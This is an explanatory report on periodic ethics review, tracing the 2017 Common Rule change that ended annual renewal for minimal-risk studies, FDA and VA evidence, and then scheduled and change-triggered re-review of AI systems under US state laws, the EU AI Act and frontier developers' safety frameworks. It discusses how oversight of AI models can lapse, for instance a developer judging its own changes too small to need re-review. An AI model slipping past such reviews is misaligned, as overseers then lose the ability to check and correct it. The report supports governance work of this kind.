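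### The argument over dropping it

Some institutions changed their review schedules before the federal government acted. The Common Rule required review at least once a year only for the research it covered, so institutions had some freedom over the rest. The University of Michigan tried two-year approvals for studies without federal funding. Two-year approval halves the number of renewals but keeps a fixed date for each study's next review.

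The federal government took up the question on 26 July 2011, when HHS published an early notice asking for comments on how to modernize the Common Rule. The notice's title listed better protection for subjects and less "burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators" as aims. HHS and 15 other departments and agencies followed with a formal proposal on 8 September 2015.

Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, note that many researchers strongly support ethics review and object to it only where it takes time and resources without adding to protection. By that standard, the hours spent on renewals are a burden only if renewals don't protect anybody, and hardly anyone had measured whether they do. Bell and colleagues had concluded in 1998 that the review system gave adequate protection at a reasonable cost, but their evidence was the opinions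 of more than 2,000 researchers, board members and officials.

Without such measurements, the case for dropping renewals rested mainly on reasoning about risk. The board expects little harm from a minimal-risk study and looks at it again when researchers submit an amendment or report a problem. A yearly renewal mostly confirms that a study, such as an anonymous questionnaire, hasn't changed. It is sensible to hope that boards would spend the time saved on riskier trials, but they could equally spend it on other paperwork.

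The argument against dropping annual review is that the board must then rely on investigators to submit amendments and report problems, and that it loses its only scheduled review of the whole study, along with any effect the renewal deadline had.

Another difficulty is that the board judges whether a study is minimal-risk at the start, and the risk can rise later. Suppose researchers interview people about their immigration status and store the recordings securely. Two years later, a new law makes the police much more likely to demand such recordings. The protocol has not changed and nobody has been harmed, but taking part is now more dangerous than the board believed. A conscientious investigator would tell the board. If the investigator has not thought about the new law, a renewal date at least gives someone else a chance to consider it.

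The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) contains the final rule and the agencies' reasons for it. The agencies wrote that research had grown and diversified greatly since 1991 while oversight had stayed largely the same. More studies now analysed existing data or stored tissue without contacting the people they came from. The main risk in such studies is disclosure of private information rather than injury from a procedure, though the agencies acknowledged that disclosure can cause significant harm.

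The agencies abandoned several of their more ambitious proposals, including one to require consent for research on tissue samples with no names attached. They also decided against extending the policy to clinical trials without federal funding. They kept the proposal to end continuing review for lower-risk studies, which was one of five changes they listed as significant.

The agencies that revised the Common Rule in 2017 estimated that all the changes together would bring benefits worth $1.9 billion over ten years and cost $528 million, in 2015 dollars at a 3% discount rate. Those totals also cover new consent requirements, new exemptions and the use of a single review board for studies at several sites, so they don't measure the value of dropping annual review alone.

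The accounting also leaves out problems that a renewal might have caught. The agencies listed better protection of subjects among the benefits they could not quantify, but the only unquantified cost in their summary table is the time agencies would spend consulting each other before issuing guidance. Omitting missed problems is easier to defend for an anonymous survey than for research like the immigration interviews.

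The rule was due to take effect in January 2018. The agencies postponed general compliance to 21 January 2019, but let institutions adopt three of the burden-reducing provisions early, including the one on continuing review.

### Which studies no longer need continuing review

The exact terms are in section 46.109(f) of the HHS regulations. Unless the board decides otherwise, continuing review is not required for:

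- research eligible for expedited review;
- exempt research that needs only a limited board review;
- research, including trials that a full board approved, in which the only remaining work is analysing data or obtaining follow-up data from patients' ordinary clinical care.

A minimal-risk study still has to go to the full board, and return for review every year, if it includes a procedure that is not on the federal list for expedited review.

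A board can still require continuing review of any of these studies, but it has to record its reasons. Approval, which used to expire if nobody acted, now continues by default. In the immigration example, a careful board might have seen when it approved the study that the legal position was unstable and required yearly review for that reason. Otherwise, it would have had to learn of the new law some other way.

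Investigators must still submit amendments and report problems, so changes and incidents still trigger review. They must also follow any conditions the board set when it approved the study.

Some institutions kept a lighter yearly check-in for studies that no longer needed annual review. This can be a short form on which investigators report whether the study is still running, who is working on it and whether anything has changed. The check-in is monitoring rather than re-review, and it would not have led anyone to reconsider the interviews unless the form included a question about changes in the law. But it could help institutions find abandoned studies and prompt investigators to submit amendments that are months overdue. If someone reads the answers, the check-in keeps part of the deadline's effect for a few minutes' work.

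### The FDA's narrower proposal

The FDA's rules for trials of drugs, devices and other products it regulates also require review at least once a year. Many trials fall under both these rules and the Common Rule, so changing the Common Rule alone does not exempt them from annual review. In 2016, Congress told HHS to make the two sets of rules consistent where practicable.

The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects and Institutional Review Boards* analyses the costs and savings of a proposal to end compulsory continuing review only for trials whose remaining work is data analysis or follow-up through ordinary care. The proposal does not include the Common Rule's broader exemption for all studies eligible for expedited review. A minimal-risk study of an experimental device would therefore still need yearly review while it was enrolling patients.

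The analysis covers a different group of studies, but it is useful because it estimates the cost of renewals separately. The FDA searched a public registry and found 28,707 active trials at 277,760 sites in the United States. It estimated that 6,715 of these trials, at 80,749 sites, had reached the stage where they would no longer need continuing review. Boards would choose to keep about 500 of these reviews, so 80,249 would be eliminated.

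For each one, the FDA assumed that the whole board would save one hour. It counted 13 people (a chair, ten voting members, an administrator and an assistant) at a combined $1,438 an hour, plus one hour for an investigator or sponsor at $203. That comes to $131.7 million a year. The FDA halved this to $65.8 million because it assumed that only about half of boards and trials would benefit in the first year. Its estimates range from $21.1 million to $242.4 million.

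An hour for the whole board looks much too long, even allowing for some reading beforehand. Wagner and colleagues' figures imply about three minutes of meeting time per renewal, which fits the hurried meetings that federal inspectors saw in the 1990s. The federal list already allows one experienced member to renew most studies at this late stage without a meeting.

If one member spent an hour on each of these renewals, at the wage the FDA used of about $118 an hour, boards would save $9.4 million rather than $115.4 million. Adding the investigators' time and halving the total as before gives a saving of about $13 million a year. The FDA noted that its estimate may also be too high because it assumed a separate review at every site, while many trials now use one board for all their sites.

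Two of the FDA's assumptions are also in some tension. The FDA assumes that boards would voluntarily keep only 500 of 80,749 reviews, or 0.6%, but also that half of boards would see no saving at first. Its table of results labels the second figure as the percentage of boards that will continue to conduct continuing review. If half of them did so, they would keep about 40,000 reviews. The result depends more on how many reviews boards choose to drop than on most of the wage figures. The FDA asked for comments because it lacked good data on when trials reach this stage.

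Even $13 million is worth saving if the reviews protect nobody, and most subjects in these trials have no further procedures beyond their normal care. The FDA expected the proposal as a whole to reduce inefficiency without reducing safety. That is plausible for trials at this stage, but the analysis assumes it without testing it.

### What VA audits show after the change

The VA has audited its research in much the same way since 2010, so its audits are a good place to look for effects of the new rule. *Protecting human subjects participating in research* (Tsan and Puglisi, 2023) reports results from 107 facilities for 2010 to 2021. Each year auditors checked consent forms and examined about a third of active protocols in detail. Among other things, they recorded how many local adverse events a board had judged serious, unanticipated and at least probably related to the research.

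The share of protocols in the detailed audits that needed continuing review fell from 85% in 2018 (3,035 of 3,564) to 61% in 2021 (2,147 of 3,540). The decline was gradual, probably in part because studies approved before January 2019 could stay under the old rule until they finished.

| Year | Protocols needing continuing review | Serious unanticipated events per 100 protocols (number) | Consent forms missing or unsigned | Privacy authorizations missing |
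|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 83% | 0.39 (15) | 0.03% | 0.56% |
| 2017 | 87% | 0.36 (13) | 0.04% | 0.66% |
| 2018 | 85% | 1.09 (39) | 0.11% | 0.66% |
| 2019 | 80% | 0.42 (15) | 0.10% | 0.76% |
| 2020 | 76% | 0.54 (18) | 0.07% | 1.01% |
| 2021 | 61% | 0.37 (13) | 0.39% | 1.43% |

Serious events fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021 as continuing review declined, but this is weak evidence for the rule because 2018 was an unusually bad year. The rate in 2017, when nearly all these studies still needed continuing review, was almost the same as in 2021. The rate had also jumped about as much in earlier years under the old rule, from 0.31 in 2014 to 1.13 in 2015 and back to 0.39 in 2016.

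With so few events, only a large change would stand out. At the rate typical of the years with fewer events, auditors would expect about 14 events in 3,500 protocols. If the true rate rose by half, they would expect 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate would have to roughly double before comparing two such years gave much reason for concern, and even a doubling would be smaller than the change between 2017 and 2018.

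The published totals also combine studies of all risk levels. The studies that stopped needing continuing review were mostly ones in which nobody expected serious injuries, such as interviews and analyses of medical records. If serious events happen mainly in drug and device trials, which boards still review every year, the overall injury rate could stay the same however badly the new rule worked for minimal-risk research. Tsan and Puglisi say it is unclear whether riskier studies have more of these events.

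Failures of consent and privacy are a better measure for low-risk research, and these got worse. The share of consent forms that were missing or unsigned rose from 0.11% in 2018 to 0.39% in 2021. The number rose from 85 to 138, even though auditors checked fewer than half as many forms in 2021. An opponent of the rule could cite this increase as reasonably as a supporter could cite the injury figures.

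The timing of the increase does not fit the rule very well. The new requirements applied from January 2019, but the share of missing forms fell slightly in 2019 and again in 2020. The whole increase came in the 2021 figures. Each audit year runs from June to May, so 2021 was probably the first full audit year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many researchers could not meet participants in person to get a signature. Missing privacy authorizations, which allow researchers to use a patient's health information, had been rising slowly since 2016, more than two years before the rule applied.

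A board's yearly review probably would not have prevented many of these failures either. At renewal, the board looks at the form's wording but, unlike the VA's auditors, does not normally go through the signed copies. At most, the approaching deadline might prompt an investigator to check the signatures.

Tsan and Puglisi conclude that none of their five measures deteriorated between 2010 and 2021 and that the VA's protections appeared to be effective. For consent, the finding of no deterioration depends on comparing only the first and last years with data, when the rate was 0.36% (2012) and 0.39% (2021). The VA had shown that it could do much better by lowering the rate to 0.03% in 2016, but the rate then rose thirteenfold by 2021.

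The audits can cover up to three years of a study, so some of what they recorded in 2021 may have happened before the rule applied. There is also no comparison group of similar studies that kept their annual review over the same period, so the effect of the rule cannot be separated from that of the pandemic or anything else that changed at the VA in those years.

Tsan and Puglisi suggest using their measures to compare results before and after the new rule. Comparing studies that ran at the same time under the old and new requirements could be stronger. Where an institution left its older studies under the old requirements, a survey approved in December 2018 still needed annual renewal, while a similar one approved in February 2019 did not, and both went through the pandemic. Auditors could count missing consent forms, unapproved changes and unreported problems in each group. They would need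 each study's approval date and risk level, and enough minimal-risk studies to detect a difference in such rare failures.

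## Re-reviewing AI on a schedule, and how long the interval should be

US research boards no longer have to re-review most minimal-risk studies every year, but lawmakers have since put yearly duties into several AI laws. What must be reviewed varies by law, but it is usually the developer's safety policy or its compliance with the law. The laws usually don't require anyone to decide again whether a particular system may stay in use.

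### What the current rules review, and when

| Rule | What falls due | What the reviewer examines | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yearly framework review; risk summaries every three months | The developer's safety policy; its own assessments of internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York State, RAISE Act | The same | The same | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
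| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly framework review; yearly independent audit | The developer's safety policy; its compliance and internal controls | Signed in July 2026; both duties start in January 2028 |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit | The hiring tool | The city has enforced it since July 2023 |
| EU AI Act, Article 44 | New assessment when a certificate expires, after at most four or five years | The system, if an outside body certified it | High-risk requirements apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
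| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Framework assessment at least every 12 months | The developer's safety policy | Voluntary; the rules behind it have applied since August 2025 |

The three state laws mainly cover the same companies. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes these as developers with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one.

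California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the company to review this framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same wording. A company could meet this requirement by rereading the document and changing nothing, without retesting any model.

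The summaries due every three months are closer to a review of the models themselves. They cover catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning the company's use of its own models, such as to write code or run experiments. But developers must send a summary of "any assessment", which does not clearly require a new assessment each quarter. A developer can also choose another reasonable schedule. In California it only has to tell the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while in New York the state office has to agree. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators receive summaries without the underlying test data, so they have to trust the company's account.

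Both laws require a report when a developer releases or substantially modifies a model that the public uses, but neither sets a date for reviewing the model again. If the model stays on sale unchanged for three years, only the developer's own framework could require a scheduled re-review.

An outside auditor conducts the Illinois audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains each deviation and recommends improvements.

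Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons. The auditor can establish whether the tests took place and whether the company's controls worked. The audit doesn't cover whether a model released 14 months ago is still safe to offer, unless the framework promises to revisit that question. If the developer promised to re-review each model every year, the auditor would check that the reviews happened.

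New York City's rule does apply to the system, and it lets an employer use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compares these rates using "impact ratios". If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

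Once the audit is more than a year old, the employer has to stop using the tool, much as a study has to stop when its approval lapses. But the law's three main duties are to get the audit, publish a summary and notify candidates, and none of them sets a minimum ratio. Because an employer can publish a poor result and still keep using the tool under this law, the audit is monitoring on a fixed date rather than re-review.

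The EU comes closest to scheduled re-review. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, certificates from outside assessors last at most four years for the listed high-risk uses and five years for AI in regulated products, and a provider can extend one only after a re-assessment. However, providers assess themselves for every listed use except biometrics, so most systems on the list will have no certificate to renew.

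If an outside body certifies a biometric system in December 2027, when the requirements for the listed uses start to apply, the system might not have a scheduled re-assessment until December 2031.

Developers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's Code of Practice or show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. According to the law firm Kennedys, developers who follow the code undertake to assess their framework at least every 12 months and to run lighter evaluations of the model at trigger points. The 12-month limit therefore applies to reviews of the framework, while events determine when the model is tested.

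### How to calculate an interval

Most of these rules use a year, as the Common Rule did. Whether a year is sensible depends on what a review costs and how much harm builds up while nobody looks. Five quantities are enough for a rough answer:

- **c** is the cost of one review.
- **T** is the time between reviews, in years.
- **λ** (lambda) is the average number of new problems a year.
- **h** is what each problem costs per year until a review finds it and someone fixes it.
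- **p** is the probability that a review catches a problem that is there.

Reviews cost c/T a year. A problem is equally likely to start at any point between two reviews, so on average it waits T/2 for the next one. If that review misses it, the problem lasts another T, and so on. Catching it takes 1/p reviews on average. The problem therefore lasts T/2 before the first review and T for each of the other 1/p − 1, which comes to T(1/p − 1/2). Multiplying this by λ and h gives the yearly harm, so:

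yearly cost = c/T + λhT(1/p − 1/2)

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which happens at:

T = √(c / (λh(1/p − 1/2)))

At that interval, an organization spends as much on reviews as it loses to problems that go undetected between them. An organization that spends $50,000 a year on reviews but loses $2 million to faults discovered late is probably reviewing too rarely.

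Because the formula takes a square root, rough estimates are good enough. If problems are four times as frequent as the organization thinks, it will choose an interval twice as long as it should be, and its total cost will be 25% above the minimum.

### Two invented examples

The first example uses invented numbers for a five-year research study. A review costs $500, a problem has a 1% chance of starting each year (λ = 0.01), and a problem costs $20,000 a year until someone finds it.

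The formula is for a system that runs indefinitely, so it needs a small adjustment for a study that ends. Without review, a problem lasts until the study closes, which is two and a half years on average. The expected harm is 0.01 × 2.5 × $20,000, or $500 a year. Annual review means four reviews, since one on the last day would be pointless, and they cost $400 a year spread over the five years. If they catch every problem, problems last six months on average and add $100 a year in expected harm. The total is $500 a year, the same as without review.

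| Schedule for the five-year study | Yearly cost if λ = 0.01 | Yearly cost if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $500 | $5,000 |
| Annual review that catches everything | $500 | $1,400 |
| Annual review that catches half | About $620 | About $2,600 |
| One review halfway that catches everything | $350 | $2,600 |
| One review halfway that catches half | $475 | $3,850 |

For the safer study, annual review that catches every problem breaks even with no review, and annual review that catches half costs more than it saves. A single check halfway through does better than either. For a study with ten times the risk, even annual review that catches half the problems cuts the total cost nearly in half. This supports matching review to risk, but the result for the safer study depends heavily on the invented price of a review. At $110 a review, close to the rough estimate for VA boards' own spending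 in 2001, annual review that catches half would bring the total cost to about $310 a year and would be worth having.

The second example, also with invented numbers, is an AI system with no planned end date. A thorough review costs $200,000. A new problem arises every two years on average (λ = 0.5), and because many people use the system, each problem costs $4 million a year until someone finds it. A review catches half the problems. The formula gives an interval of 0.26 years, or about three months.

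At that interval, reviews and undetected problems would together cost about $1.55 million a year. Monthly reviews would raise the total to $2.65 million, mostly in review fees, and yearly reviews would raise it to $3.2 million, mostly in harm from undetected problems. With one review every four years, the longest interval for the EU's listed uses, the total would be about $12 million.

These totals apply only if scheduled reviews are the sole way to find problems. In practice, monitoring might reveal some and users would report others, so λ should count only the problems that would stay hidden until a scheduled review. If other routes promptly caught three-quarters of the problems, λ would fall to 0.125 and the best interval would double to about six months. A hospital with good monitoring can reasonably schedule fewer reviews than one without it.

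An organization could estimate λ from its records of past faults. Those records are less useful for estimating p because they omit the faults that every review missed. To measure p more directly, the organization could plant known faults in a test copy of the system and count how many a review finds. GAO's list of ideas for research boards includes a similar method, the use of mock protocols.

### Where the formula goes wrong

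The calculation assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching each problem. But a hospital committee that tests its summarizing tool only on adults' records won't find a fault that affects only children's records, however often it repeats the test.

Suppose the reviewers of the invented AI system always find half of all problems and can never find the other half. Their average success rate is still 50%, but a three-month interval no longer makes sense. The best interval for the problems they can find is about seven and a half months, and the rest keep accumulating on any schedule. The organization would do better to change the tests or bring in different reviewers.

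One real review, in New York City, missed a great deal. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city's department enforced the hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had checked 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, DLA Piper reports. If all 17 were genuine, the department caught about 6% of them.

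With a p of 6%, the formula would give a review interval of four weeks for the invented AI system. But repeating the department's check that often would probably have achieved little, because its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office and would most likely have missed the same things again. They were checking documents for compliance, which is easier than judging a complicated system, so 6% is not an estimate for AI reviews in general. But it shows that a low p can be a reason to fix the review before repeating it more often.

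The formula also assumes that problems arise at a steady rate. Many AI problems probably come with updates, because an update can change a system's behaviour for all its users at once. Suppose the vendor of the invented system updates it every six months and every problem comes with an update. Two reviews a year, each held straight after an update, would bring the total cost to $1.4 million. Holding them just before the next update instead would bring it to $2.4 million, because each new problem would have had six months to cause damage.

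An organization that knows its vendor's release dates could schedule its reviews to follow them. Other problems are unrelated to updates. For example, users may find new ways around a safeguard, or patients may change while the software stays the same. These problems are more likely to arise at irregular times, so the formula suits them better.

Very large harms are harder to account for in the formula. The three state laws deal with risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A yearly chance of one in a thousand of losing $1 billion would add $1 million a year to h. But an estimate of that chance could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, which would make the interval wrong by up to a factor of ten. A scheduled review also cannot undo a disaster, so developers need to look for such problems before release.

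### Whether fixed dates are worth having

A scheduled review is due whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. The other triggers rely on someone speaking up, such as a vendor who announces an update or a doctor who reports a bad summary, and that person may have reasons to keep quiet. The EU's Code, for instance, requires a model to be re-reviewed when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have materially undermined its earlier safety case. Kwon and Casper note that the developer makes that judgement itself. A company that wants to avoid the work can treat each change as too small to matter, but a yearly review would still be due.

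A review deadline is most effective when a system has to stop unless someone renews its approval. Under New York City's law, an employer without a current audit has to stop using the tool. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer that misses its yearly framework review has broken the law, but its models stay in service. Automatic stops can also cause harm, as research boards know. Patients may be harmed if a hospital loses a useful tool because a committee missed a deadline.

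New York City's experience weakens the argument that scheduled reviews don't depend on anyone reporting anything. The city relied on complaints to find employers who broke the law, and three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. Consumer Reports' *New Research* adds that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. The yearly deadline meant that job applicants didn't have to detect bias, but somebody still had to notice when an employer skipped the audit. A skipped audit should be easier to detect than bias, since an inspector with a list of the tools in use could check when each was last audited. The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

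The most obvious objection to fixed dates is that a review can be out of date before the next one is due. Kwon and Casper describe quarterly reports on a constantly changing internal model as "periodic snapshots of moving targets". They imagine a company that assesses such a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to more tools, making changes daily through February. By March the model may be able to do far more, yet nothing has required the company to report a change.

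The example is hypothetical and describes the hardest case. A company that sells a model has some reason to keep each version stable, because customers build products on it, but it can change a model for its own staff at any time. A review therefore stays useful for longer at a hospital that pins its tool to one snapshot (a fixed version of the model) than at a frontier developer.

For frontier models, even a year between reviews looks long. Kwon and Casper cite two goals that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set for the company: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. These goals do not measure how fast models actually improve. But if OpenAI met both on time, its models would go from doing an intern's work to doing a researcher's in 18 months, and a yearly framework review might take place only once in that period. A policy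 written for the intern would probably need to be reviewed more often.

Shorter intervals help with staleness but can make reviewers less careful. People who check the same thing repeatedly tend to treat it as routine, as many research boards did with renewals. If an organization quadruples the number of reviews without adding staff, each one will get less attention, and p will fall.

For the invented AI system, quarterly reviews that catch half the problems bring the total cost to $1.55 million a year. If the reviewers are so rushed that they catch only a fifth, and each review still costs $200,000, the total rises to $3.05 million, almost as much as with yearly reviews that catch half. Two careful reviews a year would bring it down to $1.9 million, so an organization short of skilled reviewers should accept a longer interval than the formula gives.

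## Which changes to an AI system require a new review

A yearly review can come eleven months after the update that caused a problem. A change trigger removes most of that delay by requiring a re-review when someone changes the system, but deciding which changes should count is hard.

### What a change trigger consists of

A change trigger requires a baseline, a record of what the reviewers approved. For the hospital's tool, this would list the model snapshot, the instructions the vendor gives it, the records it can read and the test results from March. Without it, nobody can tell in October what has changed.

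The rule for which changes require a new review can be a list, such as any new model or any new tool, or a threshold, such as a rise of more than one percentage point in the error rate. A list is easy to apply because nobody has to run a test to know whether the vendor replaced the model, but it treats harmless and dangerous replacements alike. A threshold is based on the effects of a change, but someone must run a test after each update, and the test misses any effects it doesn't measure.

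The depth of the review should fit the change. A reworded instruction might need an hour of testing on fifty old cases, while a new model needs the full set of tests and a meeting. Research boards review amendments in much the same way.

The rule should also specify whether the change must wait for the review. Waiting protects patients from bad updates, but it also delays good ones, including security fixes. An exception for urgent fixes, with a review soon afterwards, would prevent most of the harm from delay.

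### Changes to the model and changes around it

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the changes that developers make after release into three layers:

- **Model layer:** further training, such as fine-tuning; distillation, which trains one model to imitate another; and quantization, a form of compression that stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs more cheaply.
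- **System layer:** the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), safety filters, the documents the system retrieves, its tools, the routing rules that send a question to one model or another, the computing budget for each answer, and the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model.
- **Surface layer:** differences between the chatbot and the version that programmers use, and a switch of model in the middle of a conversation.

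Governance rules mostly apply to the model, but people use the whole system. If the hospital's vendor kept the same model but deleted the system prompt's instruction to list every allergy, that could easily do more harm than switching to a newer model.

EU law regulates AI models and AI systems separately. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks through other software. If a vendor builds an agent on another developer's general-purpose model, the two companies have different duties. The developer could therefore change the model without triggering any review under the rules for models, and the vendor would still have to work out whether its agent needs a new review.

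### The EU test for high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, explains this as a test of whether the system is still the same one. The first assessment sets a baseline of the system's intended purpose and the requirements for working properly. After a substantial modification, the system no longer counts as the one defined by that baseline, so the first assessment no longer covers it.

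A change must meet two conditions to require a new review under the Act. The provider must not have foreseen it in the original assessment, and it must either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose. The change can be to any layer of the system, so deleting the allergy instruction or retraining the model could each require a new review if it made the tool less accurate than the Act requires.

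Retraining, a redesigned interface or a shift in performance for one group of patients may not meet this test. For such changes, Ferrario and Hatherley propose a lower threshold, at which the provider must tell affected users but does not need a new assessment.

The exception for foreseen changes is useful for systems that keep learning. A provider that has tested monthly retraining within fixed limits should not have to pay for a new assessment every month. But most providers of systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act assess their own systems, so they both write the list of foreseen changes and decide whether a change is on it. An entry such as "periodic model improvements" could cover almost anything, so the exception works well only if the provider writes down specific limits.

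To illustrate the difficulty, Ferrario describes a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older people, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes the module that explains decisions. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is "the same", but many clinicians disagree and some stop trusting it. Whether it is still the same system matters a great deal because the provider has sold licences to twelve institutions.

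On Ferrario's analysis, the system has probably become a new one unless the provider planned these changes in advance, because the new constraints and explanations change what counts as working properly. This is a philosophical argument, not a ruling, and the high-risk requirements do not yet apply. Still, the example shows that stable accuracy is poor evidence that a system is unchanged. Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer such as a hospital takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system.

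Agents make the test harder to apply because they can change without anybody updating them. An agent that stores memories of earlier tasks may behave differently in June than in January. Nannini and colleagues say the boundary between adaptation that the provider anticipated and drift that amounts to a substantial modification is unsettled. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on where it lies. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Providers of high-risk agents therefore need to keep records that make the drift traceable.

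### The one-third guide for general-purpose models

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties then cover the modification. This threshold does not apply to further training by the original developer, which the Commission treats as part of the same model's lifecycle.

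Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Another company would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations to modify it before exceeding the guide's threshold. Fine-tuning the model with 10²² operations, about a thousandth of that threshold, could still teach it to answer questions it used to refuse.

A compute threshold is attractive because a company can calculate its computation from its own bills. But the amount of computation doesn't measure how much a change affects the system. Abraham and Bucknall note that the guidance applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes at the system layer. Adding a tool or deleting a filter uses no training computation.

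Kwon and Casper report that, for the most capable models, the EU's Code of Practice lists access to additional tools and an increase in "inference compute", the computation a model uses to answer, as changes that can require an updated report on the model. A developer that lets its chatbot run code and use ten times as much computation per answer may therefore have to update its report, even if it hasn't retrained the model.

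### Plans that a regulator approves in advance

The FDA's predetermined change control plans for medical devices also allow planned changes, but the agency must authorize the plan first. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the original design, in which the manufacturer specifies the changes it expects to make and the methods it will use to make them safely. In its current guidance, the FDA also asks for an assessment of the benefits and risks of those changes.

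Suppose a system looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals without a new application, as long as the system still detects at least 92% of cases in a fixed test. A retrained version that detects only 90% would need a new application. A version that also reads CT scans would fall outside the plan altogether.

The plan moves the review earlier and lets one review cover many updates. In this example it also prevents a slow decline, because every version has to meet the same 92% floor. The plan is less useful for changes that nobody can describe in advance. A maker of pneumonia software can say roughly what the next version will do, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually can't.

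US government buyers have weaker tools. The April 2025 federal memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, asks agencies to require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features to a system already under contract. An agency that receives notice can re-review the system but does not have to.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) followed two invented programmes, one AI and one conventional, through the Pentagon's planning process for software. The guidance for that process supported delivery in small stages and general cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no direction on what should prompt retraining and how to manage declining performance. Other documents filled some of the gaps, but programme offices had to find and interpret them. The study used scenarios rather than real contracts, so some offices may write better terms than the guidance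 gives them.

### How frontier developers replaced compute multiples

The first safety frameworks from large developers used simple measures of change to decide when to test a model again. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests every three months and after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's framework from the same year set the threshold at a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set it at a sixfold increase or three months of progress in fine-tuning.

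These measures suited a period when models improved mainly through larger training runs, but they fit less well when a model also improves through tools, longer reasoning and further training on particular skills. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

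Judgements about capability and risk have replaced the multiples. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first release, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, relies on risk reports published every three to six months, which is closer to a calendar trigger, although each report covers the risk from Anthropic's models rather than the wording of its policy.

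OpenAI's rules are the most detailed on what happens after release. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that reasoning. If it concludes that something has materially undermined the reasoning (the EU Code uses the same test), it carries out a new risk assessment and updates its report on the model. Further training, a riskier use or integration, or a serious incident could all do this. The company may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

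For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code.

The second exemption is the most doubtful. Release dates slip, and customers can keep using an old model long after its successor appears. An exemption that expired if the new model was late would save nearly as much work. The first exemption is better designed because it measures change from the last update of the report, even if that was many versions ago.

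OpenAI measures capability in tiers. In cybersecurity, for example, the lowest tier covers help equivalent to what public resources offer, and the highest includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This removes the temptation to wait for proof, but it can lead to extra safeguards for models that do not need them.

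The evidence can also change while tests continue. OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach that level, and it required stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model to receive this designation.

### Reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI added another kind of change trigger in November 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and the safeguards before each move to the next stage.

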